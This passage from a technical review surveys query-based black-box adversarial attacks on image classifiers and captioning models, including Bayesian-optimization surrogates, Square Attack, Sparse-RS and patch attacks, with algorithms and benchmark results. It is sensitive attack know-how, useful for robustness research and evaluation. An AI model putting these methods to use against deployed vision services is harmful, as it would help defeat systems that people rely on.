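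Ru and colleagues' attack uses the data to choose the grouping. Every 40 queries, it draws 20 random groupings and keeps the one under which the observed scores are most probable. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to divide 588 coordinates into 12 equal groups, so the chosen grouping is still close to random. That may not matter much for small perturbations. If the score were exactly linear, any grouping would be correct, because each coordinate would contribute independently.

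### Learning the resolution

In a small test on five CIFAR-10 images, Ru and colleagues found that the best grid varied from image to image, and even between target classes for the same image. They therefore designed a version of the attack that picks the grid automatically. It reduces all past perturbations to each candidate resolution, fits a separate Gaussian process at each, and compares how well they explain the same scores:

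log p(v | grid) = −½ vᵀK⁻¹v − ½ log |K| − (t/2) log 2π

Here v contains the t scores so far and K is the matrix of kernel values on that grid. The first term favours grids on which similar perturbations have similar scores. The second penalizes a surrogate flexible enough to fit almost any scores. The attack compares grids this way every 40 queries, using only data it already has.

If all the past perturbations came from an 8×8 grid, the method cannot determine whether finer detail would help, because none of them contains any. A grid can also fit the scores well without containing a successful perturbation.

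### Two to five times fewer queries?

Ru and colleagues report that their attack needs two to five times fewer queries than earlier attacks for comparable success rates. They tested it on 50 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (450 attacks per dataset) but only one per image on ImageNet (50 attacks).

| Targeted success rate | MNIST, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 2,000 queries |
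|---|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian process | 97% | 87% | 60% |
| Gaussian process with learned grid | 98% | 87% | 32% |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 82% | 72% | 16% |
| GenAttack | 92% | 68% | 12% |
| AutoZOOM | 99% | 38% | 2% |

They then let the older attacks continue until they matched the best Bayesian success rate:

| Queries needed to match | MNIST, 98% | CIFAR-10, 87% | ImageNet, 60% |
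|---|---|---|---|
| Best Bayesian attack | 833 | about 890 | 1,985 |
| GenAttack | 2,500 or 3,500 | 5,141 | 4,711 |
| AutoZOOM | 800 | 3,880 | 19,451 |

The paper gives two MNIST figures for GenAttack, one in the text and one in a caption. With either figure, the claimed reduction in queries roughly fits the comparison with GenAttack, but on MNIST AutoZOOM needed slightly fewer queries than the Bayesian attack. AutoZOOM's results on the other datasets are hard to interpret because it minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation, while Ru and colleagues evaluated it against an L-infinity limit.

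Ru and colleagues left stronger baselines out of their comparison. They mention the block search by Moon and colleagues but exclude it as mainly for untargeted attacks, although Moon and colleagues had published targeted results. Ru and colleagues also did not test NES or the bandit attack.

Results from other papers suggest that the additive attack would still have done well. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 at the same radius, CMA-ES and the block search each needed roughly 5,000 queries to fool half the images. The additive attack fooled more than half of its ImageNet sample in under 2,000 queries. However, that sample had only 50 images, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, and the papers did not use the same images and targets.

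Neither Ru and colleagues nor Shukla and colleagues ran random search in the reduced space. Ru and colleagues' closest comparison is GenAttack, which behaves much like random search and used the same 48×48 grid on ImageNet. GenAttack succeeded there six times out of 50, compared with eight for the ordinary Gaussian process and 30 for the additive one. The gain on ImageNet therefore came almost entirely from the additive model's assumption that groups of coordinates contribute separately.

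GenAttack seems to have benefited from the coarser grid. Alzantot and colleagues reported a median of 11,081 queries with a 96×96 grid, while Ru and colleagues, using the coarser grid, found that GenAttack passed 60% success after 4,711 queries. The samples differ, but changing the grid may have saved as many queries as the additive surrogate did.

### CorrAttack: predicting one block at a time

Huang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *CORRATTACK*, gave the surrogate a much smaller problem. It does not predict the score of a whole perturbation, only how the score will change if the attack flips one block between −ε and +ε. The attack works as follows:

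1. Divide the image into blocks of 32×32 pixels in each colour channel, and set each block at random to +ε or −ε.
2. Measure the effect of flipping about 3% of the blocks.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts a flip's effect from four numbers: the block's row, column and colour channel, and a one-number summary of how that part of the original image looks.
4. Query the image with the most promising block flipped, and keep the flip if it helps.
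5. When no remaining flip looks worthwhile, split every block into four and continue.

The surrogate has only four dimensions, no matter how many blocks there are. It can be useful because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar effects, so a few measurements indicate which parts of the image are worth trying.

Each flip also changes the effects of the blocks around it. Huang and colleagues found that this influence is almost zero farther away, so the attack discards measurements near a block it has just flipped. It also discards the oldest measurements. A 224×224 image has 147 blocks at the coarsest level, and the surrogate keeps at most about 13 measurements at that level. According to the printed algorithm, the surrogate records only the flips that the attack rejected, so after the initial sample it mainly learns which areas to avoid.

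Huang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05. The three attacks below succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images they attacked, so their averages are comparable.

| Average queries | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrAttack, flipping blocks | 130 | 150 | 113 |
| CorrAttack, small steps | 389 | 419 | 334 |
| Block search | 365 | 432 | 387 |

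The small-step version uses the same kind of surrogate but changes each block by 0.03 at a time and tests both directions, which takes two queries per block. The extra query accounts for up to a factor of two in the difference, and the restriction to corners probably accounts for the rest. Without that restriction, the surrogate gave almost no advantage over the block search, which has no surrogate.

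The flipping version clearly beats the block search, but it also starts from a random pattern, which fools some networks immediately, and keeps a useful flip at once instead of ranking a batch of blocks first. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that chose the next block at random, which would have separated the surrogate's contribution from the effects of these changes. They do show that the surrogate finds some of the most effective blocks after measuring only a few, so its predictions have some value.

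CorrAttack's advantage was larger in targeted attacks. Within 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 96% to 99% of images, depending on the network, compared with 65% to 76% for the block search.

### Borrowing predictions from a substitute network

The surrogates above start with no information about which perturbations work. An attacker with a substitute network can calculate that network's loss for any perturbation without querying the target. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, used that loss as the surrogate's initial prediction.

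Let f be the target's loss and f′ the substitute's. After queries at the perturbations Θ, with losses v on the target and v′ on the substitute, the predicted loss at a new perturbation θ is

μ(θ) = λf′(θ) + k(θ, Θ) K⁻¹ (v − λv′)

The weight λ controls how much the surrogate relies on the substitute, and the second term corrects the substitute's errors so far. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the only query scored 0.40 on the target and 0.60 on the substitute, an error of −0.20. For a new perturbation one length scale away, the kernel is 0.52, so the correction is −0.10. If the substitute scores the new perturbation 0.70, the surrogate predicts 0.60.

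Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the total regret R_T, the sum over T queries of the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss at each query. For λ = 1,

R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ · √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²))

The norm ‖f − f′‖ measures how large and irregular the difference between the two losses is. γ_T is the most information T queries could provide, and σ² is the noise variance the surrogate assumes. Without a substitute, the bound uses ‖f‖ instead of ‖f − f′‖, so a similar substitute lowers the bound and a very different one raises it.

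The bound is little help in predicting how quickly an attack on images will improve. With a kernel whose maximum is 1, γ_T can be as high as (T/2) · log(1 + σ⁻²), and it comes close to this when the search space has room for T almost unrelated queries. The bound on R_T is then 2T‖f − f′‖, so the bound on average regret is 2‖f − f′‖, which does not fall as the number of queries grows.

The proof does explain why λ should vary. The weight that minimizes ‖f − λf′‖ is

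λ* = ⟨f, f′⟩ / ‖f′‖²

where ⟨f, f′⟩ is an inner product, which is large when the two losses rise and fall together. At this weight, the norm never exceeds ‖f‖, so a useless substitute at least does no harm to the bound. Two unrelated loss functions give a weight near zero. The attacker cannot calculate λ* without knowing f, so Cheng and colleagues choose the value that makes the observed losses most probable. For a fixed kernel, this is the slope of a weighted regression of v on v′.

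### How much the borrowed knowledge adds

On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues attacked 10,000 images with up to 1,000 queries each. Against each of three target networks, ordinary Bayesian optimization succeeded on at least 99.6% of images and averaged 81 to 93 queries. Adding the substitute model raised success to 100% and reduced the average to 14 to 19 queries.

The median was 11 queries, ten random and one guided. After ten random scores, the surrogate's prediction still depends heavily on the substitute's loss, and the attack follows gradients to maximize that prediction. The first guided query is therefore close to a transfer attack made with PGD on the substitute, and at least half of the successes needed no further queries. The main comparison leaves out a plain transfer attack, which could have used the same idea without the ten random queries.

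The number of queries also depended on what information the attack took from the substitute model. P-RGF, which uses only the substitute's gradient at the current image, averaged 55 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 15 for the new attack.

The ImageNet results separate the substitute's contribution from that of a lower resolution. These are success rates and average queries for 1,000 images, again with up to 1,000 queries each:

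| | Inception v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution, no substitute | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 | 77.5%, 219 |
| Full resolution, with substitute | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 | 83.6%, 189 |
| Lower resolution, no substitute | 94.1%, 104 | 98.2%, 102 | 86.7%, 170 |
| Lower resolution, with substitute | 94.4%, 81 | 98.8%, 94 | 88.2%, 148 |
| Square Attack | 76.8%, 194 | 97.8%, 95 | 71.0%, 188 |

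On Inception v3 and ViT-B/16, lowering the resolution helped more than adding the substitute. At the lower resolution, the substitute raised the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points and saved 8% to 22% of the queries. The Bayesian attacks had most of their lead over Square Attack, a form of random search, even without the substitute. On MobileNet-v2, Square Attack did about as well as the Bayesian attacks, with a median of only 17 queries.

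The substitute helped less on ImageNet because the networks there resemble one another less. The learned weight λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 after five guided steps, but only about 0.4 on ImageNet. Fixing λ at 1 was worse than using no substitute. At full resolution on Inception v3, it reduced the success rate from 89.2% to 60.8%.

Information from a substitute model helped most in attacks on image-captioning models. Cheng and colleagues tried to remove the main object from the captions of 120 images. Using another captioning model, MiniGPT-4, as the substitute raised the success rate from 45.8% to 96.7% on VPGTrans and from 79.2% to 90.8% on mPLUG-Owl.

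Using a substitute also helped against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, provided that the substitute was adversarially trained too. Within 1,000 queries, Square Attack fooled the network on 13.2% of images, ordinary Bayesian optimization on 26.1%, and Bayesian optimization with the substitute on 36.2%. A little over half of the improvement over Square Attack therefore came without the substitute.

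*Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* describes another combination of transfer and Bayesian optimization, which searches a low-dimensional space with 1,000 queries.

### Back to estimating gradients

Shukla and colleagues had called Bayesian optimization at full resolution practically infeasible, but according to the first row of the ImageNet table, it fooled Inception v3 on 89.2% of images with at most 1,000 queries.

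*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) cites recent work that offers a possible explanation. Ordinary Gaussian processes can do well in many dimensions if their length scale grows with the dimension, which keeps past queries relevant. The surrogate still gives nearly identical predictions for random new perturbations, but the optimizer can search for higher predictions instead of choosing at random. The predictions rise towards combinations of the changes that have scored well.

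GRAPE makes this local climbing explicit. It uses attacks as one of several test problems for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization, along with finding better prompts for language models. A Gaussian process over a function also implies a Gaussian prediction for its gradient, even if the attacker never observes the gradient. GRAPE first queries a few points near the current one to make that prediction more certain, then chooses a direction to move in.

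The method minimizes a loss, so it looks for directions with a negative slope. Suppose the slope in direction u has a predicted mean m and standard deviation s. An earlier method picks the direction most likely to go down. GRAPE picks the one with the largest average decrease, counting only the cases in which it does go down:

score(u) = s · [φ(m/s) / Φ(−m/s) − m/s]

Suwandi and Yin compare a direction with m = −2 and s = 1 to one with m = −0.2 and s = 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of going down, so the earlier method ranks them equally. GRAPE scores them 2.05 and 0.21, respectively, and picks the first, which is steeper.

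The formula also has a weakness, because it ignores cases where the loss rises. A direction with m = 0 and s = 3 is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, but it scores 2.39, higher than both of the other directions. If increases in loss counted as zero, as they do in expected improvement, it would score 1.20, below the 2.01 of the steep, reliable direction. The queries that GRAPE uses to reduce uncertainty should make such cases less common.

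Suwandi and Yin report an average 5.4-fold speedup over their baselines in black-box attacks. Like NES, GRAPE uses queries to estimate a gradient before each step. However, its Gaussian process can also reuse scores from earlier points, much as the bandit attack reuses its past guesses.

### Mapping many adversarial inputs

All of these attacks stop when they find one adversarial example. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) want a varied collection for auditing a model, so their method, ATLAS, estimates the region where the score is above the threshold for success instead of searching for the maximum score.

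ATLAS fits a surrogate to the scores, then fits a second model to the surrogate's errors on a separate random sample. It subtracts the predicted errors and uses the corrected surrogate to place small search areas along the predicted edge of the adversarial region and inside it. New queries along the edge show which inputs succeed and which fail, while most queries inside the region should produce another adversarial example. An ordinary optimizer would be unlikely to sample either type of area evenly.

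Gibson and colleagues first tested ATLAS on mathematical functions with 100 inputs, where the target region filled 5% of the space. They allowed 650 queries and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect map and low if the map misses much of the region or includes much that lies outside it.

| F1 score by number of queries used for error correction | None | 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley function | 0.16 | 0.32 |
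| Rastrigin function | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| Rosenbrock function | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The correction helps a lot, but the maps remain rough. On the Ackley function, the corrected surrogate identified only 23% of the region. Image attacks have far more dimensions, unless they work at a low resolution. Gibson and colleagues also report that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, ATLAS produced more representative sets of attacks than NES, SignHunter (which estimates only the signs of the gradient) and the attack by Ru and colleagues.

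### Which budgets favour a surrogate

A Gaussian process reduces the number of queries an attack needs but adds computation. Huang and colleagues timed untargeted attacks on 20 ImageNet images. The additive attack took 29 to 41 seconds per query, or about one and a half to two and a half hours per image. Shukla and colleagues' attack took 1.6 seconds per query between the 150th and 200th queries, and 10.5 seconds between the 800th and 1,000th. CorrAttack took about 0.1 seconds per query throughout, because its surrogate has four inputs and discards old measurements.

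Surrogates did best with about 200 to 1,000 queries, or up to about 2,000 in targeted attacks. Below about 200, random tiles fool so many images that an untargeted attack on an undefended network is a poor test of a surrogate. Above 1,000, the block search and the bandit attack overtook the Bayesian attack in Shukla and colleagues' own experiments. The evidence for surrogates is strongest where random patterns rarely work, as in Ru and colleagues' ImageNet test and Cheng and colleagues' attacks on adversarially trained networks. With 100,000 queries, CMA-ES and the block search succeed on practically every targeted image, but Ru and colleagues did not run their ImageNet attack beyond 2,000.

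Bayesian optimization should be ideally suited to attacking commercial services that charge for each query. Huang and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision with up to 500 queries for each of ten images. The additive attack removed the top label from three images, the block search from seven and CorrAttack from eight. Ten images are too few to rank the attacks, but the results give no sign that a surrogate over the whole perturbation is worth using.

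## Square Attack, Sparse-RS and the evolutionary replies, 2019 to 2026

Square Attack recolours one randomly placed square, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. It does almost no work to choose what to try next, whereas that choice is most of the work in Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES. It still needed far fewer queries on average than CMA-ES, the block search or the bandit attack, which made it hard to attribute those attacks' success to their more elaborate optimizers.

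### One square at a time

The main version, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is score-based and works under an L-infinity limit:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change every colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square of side h.
3. Choose +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel, and give every pixel in the square that change in place of its current one.
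4. Query the network and keep the new square if the margin improves. Stop on success, or return to step 2.

Every candidate is therefore a corner of the L∞ ball, except at pixels that reach 0 or 1 first. Unlike the blocks and tiles of earlier attacks, the squares don't have to line up with a grid, and they can overlap to form finer shapes.

The side h follows a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, and this share halves at set points. With a budget of 10,000 queries and a 224×224 image, the sides are:

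| Queries so far | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 50 |
| Up to 50 | 35 |
| Up to 200 | 25 |
| Up to 1,000 | 18 |
| Up to 2,000 | 13 |
| Up to 4,000 | 9 |
| Up to 6,000 | 6 |
| Up to 8,000 | 4 |
| Up to 10,000 | 3 |

For a different budget, the attack stretches or compresses the schedule, so the attacker has to choose the budget in advance.

The L2 version is more complicated because all the pixels share one limit, so strengthening the perturbation in one place means weakening it elsewhere. Each step picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign in the other.

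### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues' argument starts from the filters in the first layer of a convolutional network. The attacker doesn't know a filter's weights. But the most that a perturbation can change the filter's output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights that it covers, so this limit is highest where the whole filter lies inside the changed area. An s×s filter fits inside an a×b rectangle at

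(a − s + 1) · (b − s + 1)

positions. With 36 pixels to change and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square allows 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 rectangle 10 and a 2×18 rectangle none. The paper proves that for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square is best.

This explains why a compact change should beat scattered pixels, but it is a weaker explanation for using a square of a single colour. A change reaches the limit only if its sign matches the sign of each weight. A uniform change alters the output by ε times the plain sum of the weights. That sum is zero for many filters that detect edges, so those filters would respond only at the square's borders.

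Another argument in the paper for using a single colour is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so changing them in the same direction makes their effects add up. If all 2,500 pixels of a 50×50 square had equal gradients, changing them in the same direction would have 2,500 times the effect of changing one pixel, while changes in independent random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a net effect about 40 times that of one pixel on average.

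The drawback is that some perturbations become hard to find. If the gradients alternate in a chessboard pattern, their effects inside any square with an even side cancel exactly. (The paper prints this pattern as (−1)^{kl}, which does not cancel, but it must mean (−1)^{k+l}.) Andriushchenko and colleagues' proof that the search converges therefore covers only a variant with independent signs. The proof also assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation, so the evidence that the attack works in practice comes from experiments.

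### Results on ImageNet

The untargeted comparison allowed 10,000 queries at ε = 0.05. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average and median queries over successes.

| | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 96.6%, 957, 218 | 98.6%, 727, 136 | 98.0%, 394, 36 |
| Block search | 98.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| CMA-ES on tiles | 99.2%, 630, 259 | 100%, 270, 143 | 99.9%, 219, 107 |
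| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners only | 97.7%, 424, 20 | 98.8%, 417, 20 | 99.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 471, 95 | 99.9%, 129, 39 | 99.7%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197, 24 | 100%, 73, 11 | 100%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack had the lowest average query count on every network, and no attack had a higher success rate. It lost only on the median for Inception v3, where diagonal CMA-ES needed 20 queries and Square Attack needed 24. On VGG16, the median of one query means that the stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any search.

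Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the CMA-ES and block search results from the original papers, which tested different images. The CMA-ES figures also come from runs with a cross-entropy loss, while Square Attack used a margin loss. Even with a margin loss, CMA-ES averaged two and a half times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception v3.

The bandit attack's published code chose test images without the preprocessing that the networks expected. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, the attack's failure rate on VGG16 was 2.0% instead of the published 8.4%. Square Attack still outperformed it in a small independent test by Wang (2022), *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*. On Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 217 queries with 0.5% failures, compared with 1,339 queries and 8.4% failures for the bandit attack.

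In targeted attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack always succeeded within 100,000 queries. It used 4,584 queries on average, about 30% fewer than CMA-ES. The researchers used the cross-entropy loss here instead of the margin loss. They suspect that with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive improvements to the margin undo one another.

In targeted attacks under the L2 norm, however, Square Attack did worse than the bandit attack. With 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack.

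Square Attack also did well with very few queries, a setting that should suit Bayesian optimization. Within 200 queries, it outperformed Shukla and colleagues' Bayesian attack by about 20% on all three networks.

### How much the squares contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues then kept the rule for accepting changes and varied everything else. Every version below fooled ResNet-50 on all the images, so their averages are directly comparable. "One colour" means one sign per colour channel across the whole change.

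| Change proposed at each step | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square, independent signs | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square, all channels up or all down | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle, one colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
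| Square, one colour | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square, one colour | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square, one colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square, one colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Replacing scattered, independently coloured pixels with single-colour squares cut the average number of queries from 401 to 73. The starting pattern had less effect on the average, but starting with vertical stripes instead of random pixels more than halved the median. Vertical stripes also did better than horizontal ones, which does not follow from an argument about square filters.

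In the first row, random search over corners, without squares, averaged 401 queries on ResNet-50. That is fewer than the bandit attack's 727 and about the same as diagonal CMA-ES on tiles, but more than full CMA-ES's 270. Plain random search was therefore already competitive, and adding squares put it ahead.

The squares serve much the same purpose as tiles, but they don't shrink the search space in the same way, because overlapping squares can build a huge variety of corners, including ones that no coarse grid could express. Instead, they change the order in which the attack tries corners, with large uniform patches first and fine detail later. Strictly, this makes the squares part of the optimizer, but they add knowledge about images and convolutional networks rather than a better way of learning from past queries, since Square Attack stores only its current best perturbation.

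The experiment does not test a genetic algorithm or CMA-ES that proposes the same squares. It shows that random search can work without a population if its proposals are good, but not whether adding one would improve the search.

The exact square sizes have little effect on an undefended network. The average stayed below 140 queries when the attack started with anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the pixels. Wang tried two other sets of halving points, and the average on Inception v3 rose from 218 queries to 236 with one and 272 with the other. Changing several squares per query raised the average more, doubling it to 431 with 16 squares.

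### A check on misleading gradients

Like GenAttack, Square Attack still works where a network's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, allowing an L2 perturbation of size 2.5. PGD with 100 random restarts left the network's accuracy at 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced it to 2.4%. Another defence averages the network's output over random points around the image. With this defence, accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack.

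Even in such cases, gradient-based attacks can sometimes find the adversarial examples if given enough restarts. Clean logit pairing, a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to different images, kept 62.4% accuracy on MNIST against one run of PGD, but only 4.1% against PGD with 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 6.1% with less computation.

On networks with ordinary adversarial training, the two approaches performed similarly. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the best known attack with full access to the model reduced accuracy to 88.13%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, Square Attack set a new record by reducing accuracy to 92.58%, compared with the previous best of 93.33%. But these results took up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of up to 20,000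 queries each.

Square Attack has mainly been used as a safeguard of this kind. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, includes it alongside gradient attacks. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack was stronger than AutoAttack's gradient attacks on all nine MNIST networks in the AutoAttack paper.

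### Learning the schedule

AutoAttack uses its own schedule for the size of the squares, starting at 80% of the pixels. Its budget is 5,000 queries, but it halves the share at the points intended for a budget of 10,000, so the squares stay large for longer. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether a small neural network could choose better sizes and colours than either hand-made schedule.

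The network that sets the size has two hidden layers of ten units and only two inputs. One is the number of queries so far. The other is a running record of recent success:

R_t = γ · R_{t−1} + (1 − γ) · r_t / 0.25

Here r_t is 1 if the last square improved the loss and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly old results lose weight. Another small network sets how often to try each of the eight possible colours, using similar records for them.

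Yatsura and colleagues trained both with gradients on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, rewarding them for the immediate effect of each square. The team then used both, without gradients, against 16 other robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 8/255. The gain below is how many percentage points further accuracy fell than with the better of the two hand-made schedules.

| Query budget | Average gain | Range over the 16 classifiers |
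|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The learned schedule lowers accuracy faster but ends at roughly the same level. On one classifier, accuracy fell to 63.9% after 500 queries with the learned schedule and to 69.5% with the better hand-made one. After 5,000 queries, the figures were 49.8% and 50.8%. The classifier's listed robust accuracy is 43.21%, so on many images where adversarial examples exist, none of these schedules found one.

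Most of the gain came from the learned square sizes. In a separate test, the learned colours lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points, though they were clearly more likely to make a square lighter or darker in all channels at once. The learned sizes shrink over time, as the hand-made ones do, but more slowly when many squares succeed. This closely resembles the step-size rule of the (1+1) evolution strategy. Square Attack had dropped that kind of adaptation, although adapting the size helped at small budgets.

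The gains were much larger in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the attack with the original schedule still failed on 34.4% of the images after 5,000 queries, compared with 12.1% with the learned schedule. The original may have been at a disadvantage, because Yatsura and colleagues started it with squares covering 1% of the image, a setting that Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen for targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries.

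### Swapping pixels

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies random search to attacks that may change only k pixels, but by any amount. The attack first gives k random pixels extreme colours, with every channel at 0 or 1. At each step, it restores some of them to their original values, gives the same number of other pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the swap if the margin improves. With k = 50 and 10,000 queries, it starts by swapping seven or eight pixels at a time and swaps only one from query 4,000 onwards.

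The one-pixel attack could come close to an exhaustive search on CIFAR-10, but there are far too many sets of 50 pixels for that. Croce and colleagues explain why random swaps can still work by analysing a linear classifier with d binary inputs. The best attack changes the k most useful inputs, and finding them by measuring every input takes about d queries. But perhaps any k of the m most useful inputs would do. If the current set contains i of these, a random swap of one input adds another with probability

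(k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k)

The expected number of queries to collect all k is the sum of the inverses of these probabilities:

E[t] = (d − k) · k · Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} 1 / ((k − i)(m − i))

An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 values, and 50 pixels contain k = 150 of them. The formula gives about 8,500 queries if any 150 of the top 15,000 values can fool the classifier, far fewer than measuring every value would take. It gives about 37 million if only the top 150 can. Random swaps are therefore efficient only when many different sets of pixels can fool the classifier.

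The experiments suggest that this is usually the case. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each network misclassified after an attack on 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, including those it already misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adapted to the L0 limit | Full | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| The same, with estimated gradients | Scores, 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |
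| CornerSearch | Scores, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

CornerSearch first tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries, and then combines the best pixels. Sparse-RS did better with a fraction of the query budget, probably because it tests pixels in combination from the start. Its median on VGG16 was 88 queries.

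Croce and colleagues ran no evolutionary attacks on images, so their results do not show how differential evolution would have performed. The only genetic algorithm they discuss for sparse attacks targets Android malware detectors, and they set it aside because it relies on a separate model to rank the features.

Sparse-RS also beat PGD, which had full access to the network. This is closer to evidence of a new kind of adversarial example than most results so far, but PGD may have been a weak attack here, because it takes small, continuous steps while each pixel is either chosen or not. When the limit was 50 colour values instead of 50 whole pixels, seven gradient attacks with full access had success rates from 21.0% to 89.6% on VGG16, and Sparse-RS reached 92.8%. In targeted attacks on 150 colour values, the best gradient attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on VGG16 and 94.2% on ResNet-50,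 compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS. The large spread among the gradient attacks suggests that their design was a bigger problem than any lack of information in the gradients.

Random search had a clearer advantage on two MNIST classifiers that run an optimization for every prediction, which makes gradients impractical to compute. By changing 12 pixels, Sparse-RS raised their error rates to 55% and 51%. The best earlier attacks had reached 31% and 28%.

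### Patches and frames

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) replaced part of a picture completely instead of changing all of it slightly. Its patch, optimized by gradient descent over random positions, sizes and rotations, worked on many images. Croce and colleagues used random search instead, mostly to make a separate patch for each image. Their method, Patch-RS, starts with a patch made of 1,000 random coloured squares laid over one another. In untargeted attacks, it then repeats a cycle of four changes to the patch's contents, made much as in Square Attack, and one change to its position.

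| Success rate | VGG16, untargeted, 20×20 | ResNet-50, untargeted, 20×20 | VGG16, targeted, 40×40 | ResNet-50, targeted, 40×40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, full access | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |
| The same, with estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

Patch attacks with full access to gradients did better in every comparison, and by a wide margin when the attack was targeted. A patch is a solid block of pixels that can each take any value, so a gradient attack can adjust its contents smoothly and only has to choose a position. This supports the view that gradient attacks did poorly on scattered pixels because choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem.

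Croce and colleagues also tested attacks that change only a two-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image. Square Attack did poorly because its squares had to fit inside the frame. Letting the squares extend past the frame, using a different starting pattern and changing single colour channels together raised the success rate on VGG16 from 77.8% to 90.2%. The acceptance rule was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the proposals.

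Random search beat transfer at producing a single patch that works on many images. A targeted 50×50 patch made with PGD on ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 3.3% of the time, while one made with Patch-RS directly on VGG16 fooled it 70.8% of the time.

### What a population can still add

Random search keeps one candidate and pursues one goal. An attacker may also want a change that is hard to notice, which can conflict with making the attack effective. Dong and colleagues list this conflict among the reasons for using evolutionary methods. A population can hold several compromises at once, as in Khare and colleagues' attack on speech recognition. With Sparse-RS, the attacker must fix the number of pixels first and rerun the attack for any other number. Sparse-RS also does nothing to keep the colour changes small.

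Phoenix Williams and Ke Li addressed both points in 2023 with a multi-objective sparse attack that reduces the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes together. Their CamoPatch, from the same year, uses an evolution strategy to build a patch from semi-transparent coloured circles that resemble the part of the picture underneath. The circles matter at least as much as the evolution strategy because, unlike squares of extreme colours, they can blend into a photograph. EvoBA, an earlier evolutionary attack that changes few pixels, is closer to Sparse-RS. It mutates copies of its best image so far and continues from the fittest.

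BruSLeAttack, published in 2024, adds a Bayesian model rather than a population. It uses the model to learn from earlier queries which pixels seem to influence the score, and draws those more often. Sparse-RS, by contrast, draws new pixels uniformly, so even after thousands of queries it is as likely to pick a pixel that has repeatedly failed as one it has never tried.

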